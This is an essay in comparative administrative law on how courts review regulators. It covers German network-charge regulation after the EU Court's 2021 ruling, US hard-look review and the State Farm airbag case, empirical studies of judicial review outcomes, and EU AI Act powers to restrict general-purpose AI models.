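Until recently, the German government issued ordinances with detailed rules for how the Network Agency had to calculate network charges, including the return on equity. The European Commission sued because EU energy directives give this task to national regulators alone. On 2 September 2021, in case C-718/18, the Court of Justice ruled against Germany. It held that regulators must be free from outside instructions, including rules in government ordinances, when they perform tasks that EU law reserves for them.

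Germany argued that democracy required an elected legislature or government to set such rules. The Court replied that the European Parliament and the governments in the Council had adopted the directives, which already bound the regulator in detail. National parliaments could still scrutinise it, and people affected by its decisions could go to court. Germany also relied on the Meroni doctrine, but the Court rejected this argument because it regarded the regulator's powers as executive and closely defined.

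Parliament changed the energy law in December 2023. The agency now sets the conditions and methods for network access and charges itself, and a new Grand Ruling Chamber for energy adopts the rules that apply nationwide. The research service finds that ministers have lost much of their influence over network charges, but that several controls remain:

- Parliament sets the agency's budget.
- Members of parliament can put questions about the agency to the government, and the agency reports to parliament through the ministry on subjects such as security of supply. Parliament's power to summon ministers does not extend to the agency.
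- The government appoints the agency's president and vice-presidents, but can dismiss the president only for an important reason.
- The economics ministry supervises the agency's work on preparing for gas and electricity shortages.
- The agency must give fuller reasons for its decisions and publish them.

Lawyers disagree about whether the ministry may still instruct the agency on network charges. The energy law presupposes some power to give instructions, and the Court of Justice did not expressly rule on it. One view is that EU law now excludes instructions wherever the directives apply, which leaves very little of that power. The other view is that German democracy requires an unbroken chain of legitimacy and therefore a general power to instruct. The first view fits the Court's reasoning much better, since it would be odd to forbid a published ordinance but allow a minister to give the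 same order by letter. The research service takes no side but suggests that parliament could clarify the law.

### Did politicians push the rate up?

The agency also has an advisory council of 32 politicians, half from the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and half from the Bundesrat, which represents the states. The council proposes candidates for the agency's leadership and can require the president to attend its meetings. In August 2021, while the agency was deciding the return on equity, the council asked it to use its leeway to raise the rates. The agency later postponed its decision by six days to brief the council first, and the final rate was higher than the draft rate.

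LichtBlick, which pays network charges and wanted a lower rate, argued that politicians had interfered. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim in *Lichtblick II* (2025). Politicians, like anyone else, may express their views to a regulator. To win, LichtBlick had to show that the council had actually given an instruction or applied pressure, and that the agency had followed it. A risk of influence was not enough. LichtBlick objected that such pressure usually leaves no proof, but the court still required concrete facts.

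The sequence of events mostly supports the agency. Its president told the council in June, two months before the council's request, that an expert had found a possible distortion that might justify a higher supplement, so the agency had a technical reason before it had a political one. Still, the test is hard to meet, because a council that helps choose the agency's leaders can let them know what it wants without giving orders, and a court that looks for instructions will not detect that influence. But a stricter test could cut off one of the few regular contacts between the agency and elected politicians, and German constitutional law values such contact.

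### An agency that writes its own rules

The main objection to the 2023 reform is that the agency now both writes and applies the rules on network charges. It has built a three-level system in which general frameworks govern methods, and methods govern individual decisions. Before the reform, a company could argue that the agency had misread the government's ordinance, but now the agency is more often interpreting its own text. Lawyers disagree about whether these decisions are legal rules or administrative orders, though the statute treats them as orders.

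Supporters of the reform answer that the agency is still bound by EU directives and German statutes, and that the courts can enforce them. Some German scholars describe judicial review as an equivalent source of legitimacy. The legal scholar Hammen, whom the research service cites, objects that the rule of law requires judicial review of every authority anyway, so it cannot also compensate for a missing democratic link. This objection goes too far, because the Constitutional Court counts effective review as compensation. But the review has to be effective, and the return-on-equity cases show that the courts leave much to the agency.

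The two main defences of the agency are also in tension. The Court of Justice accepted the agency's independence partly because detailed EU rules leave it little room for political choices. The Federal Court of Justice defers to the agency because the analysis involves so many choices that no rule settles. Both can be true if the law sets the aims and the agency chooses the methods. But a choice of method can shift large sums between customers and network owners, and no one whom voters can remove is responsible for that choice.

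Some lawyers and energy companies therefore want parliament to narrow the agency's discretion and require stricter judicial review. Udo Di Fabio, a former Constitutional Court judge, criticised the courts' restraint in an opinion for the energy industry's association. The industry's interest does not make the argument wrong, but stricter review mainly helps those who can afford to sue. In the return-on-equity cases, nearly all the claimants were network operators seeking higher rates, with LichtBlick the exception.

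The reform may weaken judicial review if parliament does nothing. In the cases on the 2016 and 2021 rates, the Federal Court of Justice required full review of the facts that the government's ordinance made relevant, and gave the agency leeway only on points the ordinance did not cover. Without the ordinance, judges have fewer external standards to apply, unless they find them in the energy statute and the EU directives.

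## How does US hard-look review differ from proportionality?

Hard-look review tests an agency's evidence and reasoning, not whether the outcome justifies the burden on the people affected. It therefore protects them less well than proportionality does against a harsh but well-reasoned decision, though better when a regulator has done too little, for example by repealing a safety rule.

### The Administrative Procedure Act

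The US test comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A federal agency making a binding rule must normally publish a draft, let anyone comment on it, and give reasons when it issues the final version. Judges must set a rule aside if they find it "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". They generally work from the record, which is the material the agency had when it decided.

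Craig explains that judges at first applied those words only to extreme cases. Around 1970 the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to agency rules, began to demand fuller reasons, and the Supreme Court built on that approach in State Farm (1983). According to Craig, "hard look" means both that the agency has to support its reasons with evidence and that the court examines the reasons and evidence closely. Scholars still disagree about how often the Supreme Court itself reviews agencies that closely.

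### State Farm and the missing airbags

In 1967 the US Department of Transportation required seatbelts in all new cars, but too few people wore them. The department then turned to two devices that need no effort from the occupant: the airbag and the automatic belt, which stays attached to the door and closes around the passenger.

Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, counted about 60 official notices as the department repeatedly imposed and withdrew the requirement. For a time it let carmakers fit an ignition interlock instead, which kept a car from starting until people buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress outlawed interlock requirements in 1974. One transport secretary suspended the requirement for automatic devices in 1976 because he expected the public to resist them. His successor reimposed it in 1977, starting with large cars in the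 1982 model year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's road safety agency, estimated that the devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

Carmakers could choose either device. NHTSA had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 the industry planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Owners could easily unhook most of these belts and leave them unhooked. NHTSA therefore repealed the rule before it took effect. It said that it could not reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, and that such a small benefit would not justify a cost of about $1 billion. It also feared that people who had paid for useless belts would turn against safety rules in general. State Farm, a motor insurer, and an association of other insurers sued.

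The Supreme Court ruled for the insurers. White listed four errors that would normally make a rule arbitrary:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it.
- Its decision is too implausible to be a difference of view or a product of expertise.

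NHTSA had made the second error. If people were going to unhook their belts, the obvious answer was to require airbags, which NHTSA still considered effective. Its statement of reasons did not discuss that option, and all nine justices held this against it. The carmakers' lawyers offered reasons for rejecting airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars, but the Court would accept only reasons the agency itself had given. (Tesco, the British supermarket case, closely resembles this part of the judgment.) White added that an agency need not consider every conceivable alternative, but NHTSA had to consider airbags because the existing rule already listed them as a way to comply.

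The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. In surveys, people with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as people with manual ones. NHTSA gave these surveys little weight because the cars had interlocks and their buyers were unusual, and the Court left that judgement to the agency's expertise. But the majority thought NHTSA had overlooked inertia. A driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once hooked up, keeps working until somebody unhooks it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists wore a belt at least occasionally, and with automatic belts they might well wear one much more often. The four dissenters, led by Justice Rehnquist, thought NHTSA had adequately explained why it expected only a small increase in belt use.

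The majority did allow agencies to act on uncertain evidence. NHTSA could repeal a rule because it seriously doubted that the rule would work, even without direct evidence that it would fail. But it had to explain what the available evidence showed and, in general, why it was acting before looking for more, rather than simply recite the words "substantial uncertainty".

The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA without ordering anyone to fit airbags, and the agency could repeal the rule again if it gave better reasons. Instead, according to a later Justice Department brief, the transport secretary adopted a new standard requiring automatic protection in all new cars, to be phased in over four years from September 1986. Congress made airbags compulsory in a 1991 Act.

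### How hard do the judges look?

The Supreme Court had sounded much more deferential less than three weeks before State Farm. In Baltimore Gas (1983), it upheld the nuclear regulator's assumption that permanently stored waste would have no significant effect on the environment, and said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

In Fox (2009), the Court made it easier for agencies to change policy. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had long tolerated isolated swear words on air. In 2004 it announced that even one could break the indecency rules, and it later ruled against the Fox network over two live awards shows. The Court upheld the new policy by five votes to four. Justice Scalia wrote that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one, but it must know that it is changing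 policy and have good reasons. It must explain itself in more detail if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have come to rely on the old policy. The FCC had no studies of how a single swear word affects a child, but Scalia thought it wrong to demand evidence that nobody could obtain. In 2012 the Court set aside the FCC's findings against the broadcasters because they had not had fair notice of the new policy.

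The justices in Fox also disagreed about whether judges should be stricter with independent agencies. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the FCC's freedom from voters made it more important for courts to insist on reasons. Scalia replied, for four justices, that such agencies merely answer to Congress instead of the president. Breyer's argument seems the better one for a regulator that really is independent. In State Farm, Rehnquist had defended NHTSA partly by saying that the election of a new president was a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reassess a rule, and a regulator outside the president's control cannot use that defence. Breyer's argument now applies less in the United States, because the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may remove at will the heads of agencies that exercise executive power.

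In Prometheus (2021), the Court again sided with the FCC, unanimously upholding its decision to drop limits on owning newspapers and broadcasters in the same area. The FCC had concluded from poor data that the change was unlikely to reduce the number of stations owned by women and minorities. It had repeatedly asked the public for better evidence and received very little, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not generally require an agency to commission its own studies. A decision need only fall within a "zone of reasonableness" and be reasonably explained.

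The Court was much stricter three years later, in Ohio v EPA (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued a plan to cut pollution drifting from 23 states into other states, and separate lawsuits had temporarily removed 12 of the 23 from the plan. Five justices suspended the plan while the litigation continued, because they thought the EPA had probably failed to answer a comment asking whether its measures would still make sense with fewer states. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, replied that hardly anyone had raised this point and that the EPA's method did not seem to depend on the number of states.

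Seven County (2025) moved back toward deference. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, had approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil from a remote part of Utah. Its environmental study ran to more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court wanted more analysis of the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, told judges to defer substantially to an agency's view of how far such a study should go. He complained that overly demanding review had delayed or stopped many building projects.

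These cases can be distinguished. For instance, the comment the EPA left unanswered concerned its own plan, while the railway board did not regulate oil wells. But an agency could not easily have predicted from the wording of the test that leaving one comment unanswered would hurt its case more than leaving out most of the effects of new drilling. Mathews (2015), in *Searching for Proportionality in U.S. Administrative Law*, considers unpredictability a distinguishing feature of American review and says it is often unclear even which framework a court will use.

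### Loper Bright and the meaning of statutes

Loper Bright (2024) concerned a rule that made herring boat owners pay for the official observers they had to carry. The lower courts found the statute ambiguous and accepted the agency's reading. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as Chevron deference. It held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to interpret statutes independently (Congressional Research Service, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, 2024), though they may still give the agency's view some weight. The ruling left the arbitrary-and-capricious test in place for judgements of policy. It also accepted that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency a choice, and judges then enforce the limits of that choice. For this reason the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, cited by Willis, expects results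 to change little.

### State Farm under the four stages

Suppose a carmaker had challenged the 1977 rule on airbags and automatic belts in a court that applies proportionality. Preventing road deaths is a legitimate aim, and the rule serves it if the devices save any lives. At the necessity stage, the carmaker would need to suggest a cheaper measure that would work as well. It could propose an advertising campaign for ordinary seatbelts, but people had been ignoring those belts for years. It could also propose fines for drivers who do not buckle up, but that would shift the burden to drivers, and NHTSA had no power to fine them.

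At the balancing stage, the court would compare the cost with the lives saved. In 1980 NHTSA expected the devices to save about 9,000 lives a year once every car had them. Even if the $1 billion cost recurred every year, it would come to about $110,000 per life, so the carmaker would almost certainly lose. It would have lost under the American test too, since an appeals court upheld the 1977 rule as rational in 1979.

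Hard-look review and proportionality could lead to different results once it became clear that nearly all cars would have detachable belts. The appeals court in State Farm used an estimate that belt use had to rise by 13 percentage points for the rule to justify its cost. If the likely rise was only five points, a carmaker could argue under proportionality that the burden was now disproportionate, however carefully NHTSA had explained its decision. Under hard-look review, the carmaker would have to show a flaw in that explanation.

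The insurers' actual case, against the repeal, is harder to fit into the four stages. Proportionality starts from a burden the state has imposed on someone, but the repeal removed one. Mathews describes the classical version as a remedy for overreach, whereas in American review an agency has the same duty to justify itself whether critics say it went too far or not far enough. White held that repealing a safety standard gets the same review as making one.

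A court could still try to apply proportionality by treating the lost protection as a burden on motorists. Sparing carmakers and their customers a wasteful expense is a lawful aim, though White pointed out that Congress had meant safety to come first. The repeal would certainly save the money. But the airbag option, which decided the real case, might not count as an alternative at the necessity stage. Requiring airbags would be better for motorists, but it would not save carmakers any money, so it is not a milder way of achieving the same aim. The insurers could answer that NHTSA's true aim was to avoid wasting money on belts that people would unhook, and that airbags would achieve that. The result would then depend on how the judge described the aim.

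If the repeal survived that stage, the court would have to weigh the savings against the deaths the rule would have prevented. It would then have to either estimate for itself how many people would leave their belts attached or accept NHTSA's estimate. The Supreme Court avoided that question by sending it back to the agency.

A court that reviews outcomes might have upheld the repeal if the carmakers' lawyers had persuaded it that airbags were impractical. NHTSA's failure to analyse airbags would then have mattered less, just as the school's poor reasoning mattered less in Denbigh High School. If the court had found the repeal disproportionate, however, NHTSA could not have repeated it on the same facts, which State Farm allowed it to do.

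### Costs and penalties in US law

Mathews finds no proportionality review as such in American administrative law, but he identifies several doctrines that resemble it. Courts applying them tend to turn questions of substance into questions of procedure, focusing more on whether the agency discussed the issues thoroughly than on whether its conclusion was right.

Michigan v EPA (2015) shows how far a US court can go towards weighing burdens. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate hazardous emissions, such as mercury, from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA made that finding without considering cost, which it left until it set limits. It then estimated that the limits would cost $9.6 billion a year. The benefits of reducing hazardous pollutants that it could express in money were $4 million to $6 million, but it estimated the side benefits, mainly from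 less soot, at $37 billion to $90 billion.

The Supreme Court ruled against the EPA by five votes to four. Scalia wrote that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good, which sounds like the balancing stage of proportionality review. An essay published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reads the case as requiring agencies to give costs some consideration unless a statute prevents it. A commentator at the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, objects that Scalia himself warned in a 1997 book against rules of interpretation that "load the dice" for one side.

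But the justices did not weigh the costs against the benefits themselves. They held that the EPA had to consider costs before deciding to regulate, not afterwards as it had done, and left it to choose how. In 2016 the EPA did so and confirmed its finding. A court applying proportionality might well have upheld the original limits, because it would have weighed the burden they imposed against all their benefits, including less soot.

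On penalties, by contrast, US courts defer more to the agency. Mathews lists penalties among the decisions that courts around the world most often review for proportionality, and English judges did something similar in Hook when they lifted a market trader's lifetime ban. In Butz v Glover (1973), a US appeals court had set aside a livestock dealer's 20-day suspension for under-weighing customers' animals, calling the penalty unconscionable. The Supreme Court restored the suspension, holding that the choice of penalty was for the agency and that a penalty within the agency's powers does not become unlawful because others have received milder ones. An American company facing a harsh but well-explained penalty usually has to challenge it under the statute or the Constitution, which forbids excessive fines.

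Some American scholars now use "proportionality" for a different idea. *Proportionality in Administrative Law* (2026) proposes that more important regulations should go through more procedure, face closer review by courts, or both. Like the "double proportionality" of British competition law, this idea concerns how much scrutiny a decision needs, not how heavy a burden it may impose.

### Individual rights and public rule-making

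Rose-Ackerman (2022), in *Democracy and Executive Power*, argues that European administrative law protects individuals but neglects how governments make general rules. German courts, for example, guard people's fundamental rights but have seldom tried to make rule-makers more accountable to the public. Germany's administrative procedure law covers decisions in individual cases but not regulations. Germany, France and the UK all lack a general law like the American one that requires public consultation and reasons for binding rules.

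She attributes the difference mainly to politics. In the US, different parties often control Congress and the presidency, so Congress has a motive to impose procedures on the president's officials. A British or German parliamentary majority has little reason to constrain its own ministers. She does not think elections make up for the lack of such procedures, because a vote for a party's whole programme is weak evidence of what the voter thinks of a particular rule years later. She wants judges to enforce consultation and reason-giving without making policy themselves.

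The Regulatory Review's *Policymaking Accountability in Nation States and International Bodies* observes that repealing a protective rule helps some people's rights and harms others'. A hearing in which each person describes their own injury is a poor way to choose between the two groups. For example, nobody could say in advance which motorists the repeal of the automatic-belt rule would kill.

Critics of the American process say that it takes too long, that business interests dominate the comments, and that campaigners can flood an agency with millions of submissions, some of them from bots. Rose-Ackerman accepts much of this but notes that even the fiercest critics seldom want to abolish the process. She proposes public outreach, funding for people who cannot afford to take part, and panels of ordinary citizens. Another common complaint is that final rules often differ little from the drafts,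 but she replies that this may only mean the agency anticipated the comments.

Her criticism of Europe applies better to ministers than to independent regulators. She treats the regulation of privatised utilities as one of the exceptions to Britain's reluctance to involve judges and the public, and the German courts already require the Federal Network Agency to answer objections raised in its consultations. However, although she describes European independent agencies as usually lacking the power to make rules, the Network Agency has been setting nationwide rules on network charges since Germany's 2023 reform. As regulators gain such powers, law that concentrates on individual decisions will cover less of what they do. The legal scholar Oren Tamir, whom Willis cites, suggests that countries without the American consultation procedures may need stricter judicial review on questions of law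 to compensate.

The contrast may also be fading. In *Strengthening democracy through public participation in policymaking*, Rose-Ackerman and Riemer describe the EU and some of its member states as beginning to give the public a larger part in rule-making, and the US as making it increasingly difficult for agencies to issue rules.

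## Does the choice of test change results?

No published study appears to have had one group of judges review regulators' decisions for proportionality and another apply hard-look review to the same decisions. Researchers have instead studied how often regulators win, how individual judges vote and what happens after a regulator loses. Their results are good evidence that outcomes depend on the judges, but weaker evidence that they depend on the test.

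### Judges' politics under hard-look review

In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, Miles and Sunstein (2008) examined how US appeals judges voted on claims that the EPA or the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, had acted arbitrarily. They classed an agency decision as liberal if a company challenged it and as conservative if a union or an environmental group did. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents voted to uphold 72% of the liberal decisions and 55% of the conservative ones. Republican appointees voted to uphold 58% of the liberal decisions and 72% of the conservative ones.

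US appeals courts assign judges to cases roughly at random, so neither group of judges should have received weaker cases. This makes the evidence some of the most reliable available. Miles and Sunstein did not think politics dominated the voting, but they doubted that hard-look review was a neutral safeguard against agencies' errors and biases, and suggested that courts might soften it.

Softer review would give judges less room to act on their own politics, but it would also leave more of the agencies' mistakes uncorrected. The voting figures cannot show which effect is larger, because they record whether judges agreed with an agency, not whether the agency was right. Both agencies deal with unusually partisan subjects, so the gap may be smaller in disputes over subjects such as telephone charges. Proportionality could well have the same problem, since judges must weigh competing values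 at its balancing stage, but Miles and Sunstein did not study it.

### Do agencies win more when courts defer?

Other American researchers have studied Chevron deference, the rule on ambiguous statutes that lasted from 1984 to 2024. In *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017), Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker analysed 1,558 agency interpretations that appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. The agencies won 71% of the time. Their win rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher when judges applied Chevron than when they did not.

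The gap is large, but judges had some choice about when to apply Chevron. A judge who thought an agency was wrong could call the statute clear and never reach the question of deference. If many judges did that, agencies would win most of the cases where judges applied Chevron, even if the rule changed no decisions.

Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, avoided this problem by including cases whether or not they cited Chevron. He used language models to search about 500,000 published federal decisions dating back to 1875, and found roughly 28,000 in which a court reviewed an agency's reading of a statute. Over the past century, agencies won 58% of these cases in the appeals courts and 50% in the Supreme Court.

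He then compared the years before and after the Chevron ruling, in some versions comparing each judge only with their own earlier record. In the appeals courts, the agencies' win rate hardly changed. Nearly all his estimates of the change were reliably smaller than five percentage points. Moving a case from one regional appeals court to another picked at random would change an agency's chances by about that much on average. The Supreme Court results were less clear, partly because the justices choose which cases to hear.

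Stiglitz thinks the explanation is mostly practical. Appeals judges are generalists with a few young clerks and too many cases, so they tend to accept the agency's view whatever the official rule is. When they care strongly about a case, they can usually get around the rule. If he is right, giving courts more judges or clerks might change results more than rewording the test would. He suggests studying what happened after 1978, when Congress increased the number of appeals judges by about 35%.

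His models sometimes misidentify who won a case, but a bigger problem is that agencies may become bolder when they expect deference. A simple version of his own model shows how this could hide an effect. Suppose the limits on how far judges will let an agency stretch a statute are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the agency prefers bolder readings but gets nothing if it loses. Without deference, its best choice is 0.5, and it wins half its cases. If a new rule makes every judge tolerate an extra 0.2, an agency that kept its old reading would win 70% of the time. But it does better by moving to 0.6, where it wins only 60%, so half of the rule's effect is missing from the win rate.

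The studies by Barnett and Walker and by Stiglitz both concern questions of law. Hard-look review and proportionality mainly concern the regulator's judgement, so the studies are only indirect evidence about those two tests.

### What winners get

Many successful challengers win only a new decision from the same body. In 1990, Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott published the best-known American study of what happens next, drawing on about 2,500 appeals court decisions. They found that challengers eventually obtained major changes in roughly 40% of the cases that courts sent back.

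After losing in court, agencies seem to get their way more often when the dispute is about a general rule. A study by William Jordan, discussed in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), looked at 61 rules that the federal appeals court in Washington sent back between 1985 and 1995. In about 80% of cases, the agencies later put their policy into effect. The Competition Commission similarly recommended its supermarket test again after losing to Tesco. Jordan's finding is compatible with Schuck and Elliott's because their sample included many orders about particular people or companies, and an agency can give way to one person more easily than it can abandon a policy. Both studies are now old, and what counts as a major change or a successful policy is partly a matter of opinion.

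*The Value and Effects of Judicial Review* (Bondy, Platt and Sunkin, 2015) covered every judicial review in England and Wales that reached a final hearing over 20 months. It also surveyed claimants' solicitors on 198 of the cases and public bodies' solicitors on 54. It concluded that most successful claimants gained something tangible, such as a service they had been refused, rather than just the same decision with better reasons.

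This is encouraging for claimants, but the Law Gazette reported that only 49% of the claimants' solicitors and 25% of the public bodies' solicitors replied. Lawyers may also exaggerate how much they achieved for a client. The study covered judicial review of every kind, and a woman who needs a care package from her council is in a very different position from a supermarket chain challenging a regulator.

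### Does close review slow regulators down?

American scholars have argued for decades that courts and procedural requirements have "ossified" rule-making. On this view, an agency that expects hard-look review spends years building a record that will survive in court, or gives up on making rules.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), using data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. Agencies still issued many rules, and fairly quickly. Procedural constraints even seemed to speed rules up at first, though this effect could fade or reverse for proposals that had been pending a long time. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990, which includes the years when courts began to apply hard look review. Yackee and Yackee judged the evidence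 of a serious or widespread problem to be mixed and fairly weak.

Richard Pierce disagreed in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. He objected to their choice of data and periods, and asked what counts as slow. Measured against the deadlines Congress sets in statutes, agencies are almost always late. He added that a "veritable army" of people who know particular agencies well think ossification causes serious problems.

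Pierce has a point about the data, because the Interior Department issues many routine rules, such as those on hunting seasons, and nobody expects most of them to end up in court. A count of published rules also leaves out those that an agency never attempted because it feared losing. But missed deadlines do not show that courts are to blame, because an agency may be short of staff or Congress may have set an impossible date. Evidence on the most controversial rules would help more than either side's figures. In *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2024), the Yackees noted that researchers had still rarely tested the claim.

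### Competition authorities in 28 countries

The largest European study covers court challenges to national competition authorities in the UK and the 27 EU countries. Brook and Rodger report in *Decentralised judicial review of EU competition law enforcement* that the study's team identified 5,707 judgments from May 2004 to April 2021. Even this collection has gaps because some countries do not publish all their judgments.

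Brook and Rodger's *Comparative report* (2024) found that first-instance courts completely rejected fewer than 30% of appeals in Portugal, Belgium and the Netherlands, but more than 70% in Hungary, Latvia and Croatia. First-instance courts in almost all the countries studied could fully review both law and facts, so differences in formal powers cannot explain most of this variation.

The two exceptions were Austria, where the court could normally review only questions of law, and Cyprus, where judges checked legality and left technical matters to the authority. Courts in both countries accepted arguments about the substance of a decision in 10% of cases or fewer, compared with 50% or more in Ireland, Italy and Sweden. These low rates are consistent with a narrow test protecting regulators, but Croatia's rate was just as low, even though its judges had full powers and were reluctant to use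 them. Cypriot courts also examined the authority's procedure vigorously, so a narrow test may partly change which arguments succeed.

The team also examined whether specialist courts reach different results. The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal often overturned at least part of a decision, while Denmark's specialist tribunal rejected 65% of appeals. Generalist courts varied just as widely. But both specialist tribunals accepted a fairly high share of arguments about substance, 48% in the UK and 41% in Denmark. This somewhat supports the idea that judges who understand economics are more willing to question a regulator's analysis.

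Despoina Mantzari, a competition law scholar, reached a similar view of the UK tribunal from its judgments on sector regulators such as Ofcom. In her account, its review ranges from rigorous scrutiny of findings of fact to greater leeway for policy choices that draw on many inferences from the evidence. The generalist Court of Appeal also influences how closely the tribunal reviews decisions. Her work explains the tribunal's reasoning, but we cannot tell from judgments alone how many cases would have ended differently under another test.

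*Judicial review of regulatory decisions* (Mejía, 2021) compared 2,040 rulings on competition and telecoms regulators in Spain and the UK. Spain's generalist courts mostly checked procedure, while the UK cases dealt more with the regulator's technical judgement. The two countries have different legal traditions and different courts, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either.

There are too few cases involving EU agencies and the European Central Bank to support much of a comparison. The central bank's three early defeats over supervisory fines, for instance, all involved the same banking group. Takis Tridimas and Gabriel Gari published a wider count of challenges in the EU courts, but it covers 2001 to 2005, before the central bank became a supervisor or the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) existed.

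### Why success rates mislead

From 2004 to 2021, 58% of merits appeals in UK competition cases succeeded at least partly, counting appeals against the same decision as one. Graham (2025), in *Who Wins and Who Loses Before the Administrative Court?*, found that private parties won 29% of their cases against regulatory bodies, and 34% against public bodies overall, in the court that hears most English judicial reviews. These figures cover different kinds of cases, so they don't alone show that a merits appeal doubles the chance of winning.

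The comparison does not support that conclusion. Most of the competition appeals came from companies that could afford expert evidence and had a large fine to contest. Many successes were also modest. The tribunal annulled the whole decision in only 8% of judgments, and in 30% it changed nothing except the fine. Graham's own figures show how much the type of case matters, since claimants won 70% of cases against prisons and the Parole Board in the same court.

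The choice of which cases to count can change a success rate even more. A government-commissioned review reported in 2021 that only 12 of 5,502 challenges to a particular kind of tribunal decision had succeeded, or 0.22%. The campaign group Public Law Project replied that the fairer figure was 12 out of 45, or about 27%, according to New Law Journal's *Misleading figures blamed for low judicial review success rate* (2021). The statistics regulator agreed that the government had oversimplified. A similar problem arises in Spain, where each company can challenge a fine separately, so one badly reasoned decision can produce dozens of defeats for the authority. *Empirical Study of Judicial Review of Decisions by Spanish Competition Authority (2004–2021)* counted 1,390 judgments on 274 decisions.

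People also decide whether to sue partly by predicting what the court will do. If a lenient test makes weak claims hopeless, lawyers stop bringing them, and the remaining claims may succeed about as often as claims did under a strict test. The cost of suing also affects the decision. Bulgarian companies appealed against 42% of their authority's decisions, while UK companies appealed against 24%. Brook and Rodger suggest that low court fees and cheap lawyers may be one reason for the Bulgarian rate.

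Stiglitz estimated how far disputes that never reach court could distort his results. For the shift towards deference after 1937, he supposed that 25% of disputes stayed out of court before the change and 40% after it. The true effect on agencies' win rate could then range from a fall of 14 percentage points to a rise of 11. He doubts that this share changes that much when courts become more deferential. After Chevron, for example, the number of appeals court cases about agencies' readings of statutes did not fall (his searches found 1,710 in 1983 and 1,942 in 1985), while the number of new rules stayed fairly stable.

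Regulators adapt too. A competition authority that fears losing in court can pursue only blatant cartels or settle with companies, which protects its record in court but leaves harder cases alone. Schuck and Elliott found that US appeals courts upheld agencies in 55% of cases in 1965 and 76% in 1984, although stricter "hard-look" review developed in between. Stricter review did not obviously make agencies lose more often, perhaps because they had learned to write better reasons. The mix of cases also changed, however, so the figures are inconclusive.

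### The test and the court

The effect of judges is easier to measure than the effect of a test. Miles and Sunstein compared judges who applied the same test to similar cases and found large differences. Measuring the effect of a test in the same way would require a court to assign different tests to similar cases at random, which no court is likely to do. A change in the law is the nearest substitute, but it usually applies to every court at once, which leaves no comparison group.

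Counting the grounds that succeed does not solve this. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Judicial review trends*, based on UK cases the firm tracks, finds that claimants argue irrationality in more than 55% of cases but succeed on it much less often than on illegality. That fits the view that Wednesbury is hard to satisfy, but lawyers also often add an irrationality claim to a stronger argument because it takes little extra work. Its failure rate therefore does not show how those cases would have ended under proportionality.

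Win rates can also miss important effects. If a stricter test changed the result in one case out of fifty, the win rate would move by two percentage points, too little for Stiglitz's method to distinguish reliably from no change. That one case might still be as important as the challenge to the ban on gay people in the British armed forces, which survived under Wednesbury but failed under proportionality. Win rates also don't distinguish between a ruling that requires a regulator to write better reasons and one that bars it from ever repeating its decision, although the second helps the company far more.

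## How would each test treat an order to stop training an AI system?

A well-investigated order to halt a training run for a few months would probably survive every test described so far, while a careless one could fail any of them, for reasons that differ from test to test. No court appears to have reviewed such an order, so the comparison below uses an invented case. Existing law and current proposals show what powers a regulator might have.

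### The European Commission's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and has stricter rules for those that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. National authorities enforce most of the Act, but only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains.

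The European Commission can start by requesting documents and information. It must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline, according to its *Article 91* page. It can then evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. Its *Article 92* page says it may also request access to the source code if it gives reasons. Draft procedural rules would also cover model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

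The European Commission's *Article 93* page describes the strongest powers. The Commission may request that a company restrict the supply of a model, or withdraw or recall the model, where this is "necessary and appropriate". If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission may also request measures to reduce that risk. The company can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A company that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

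None of these provisions expressly lets the Commission stop a training run. Restricting supply would not stop the training of a model that nobody outside the company uses yet. The Commission could argue that a pause is a measure to reduce risk, since the Act also requires developers to address risks that arise during development. A company could reply that lawmakers listed withdrawal and recall, and would have listed a halt to training if they had wanted to allow it. EU judges would decide this point for themselves because it is a question of law.

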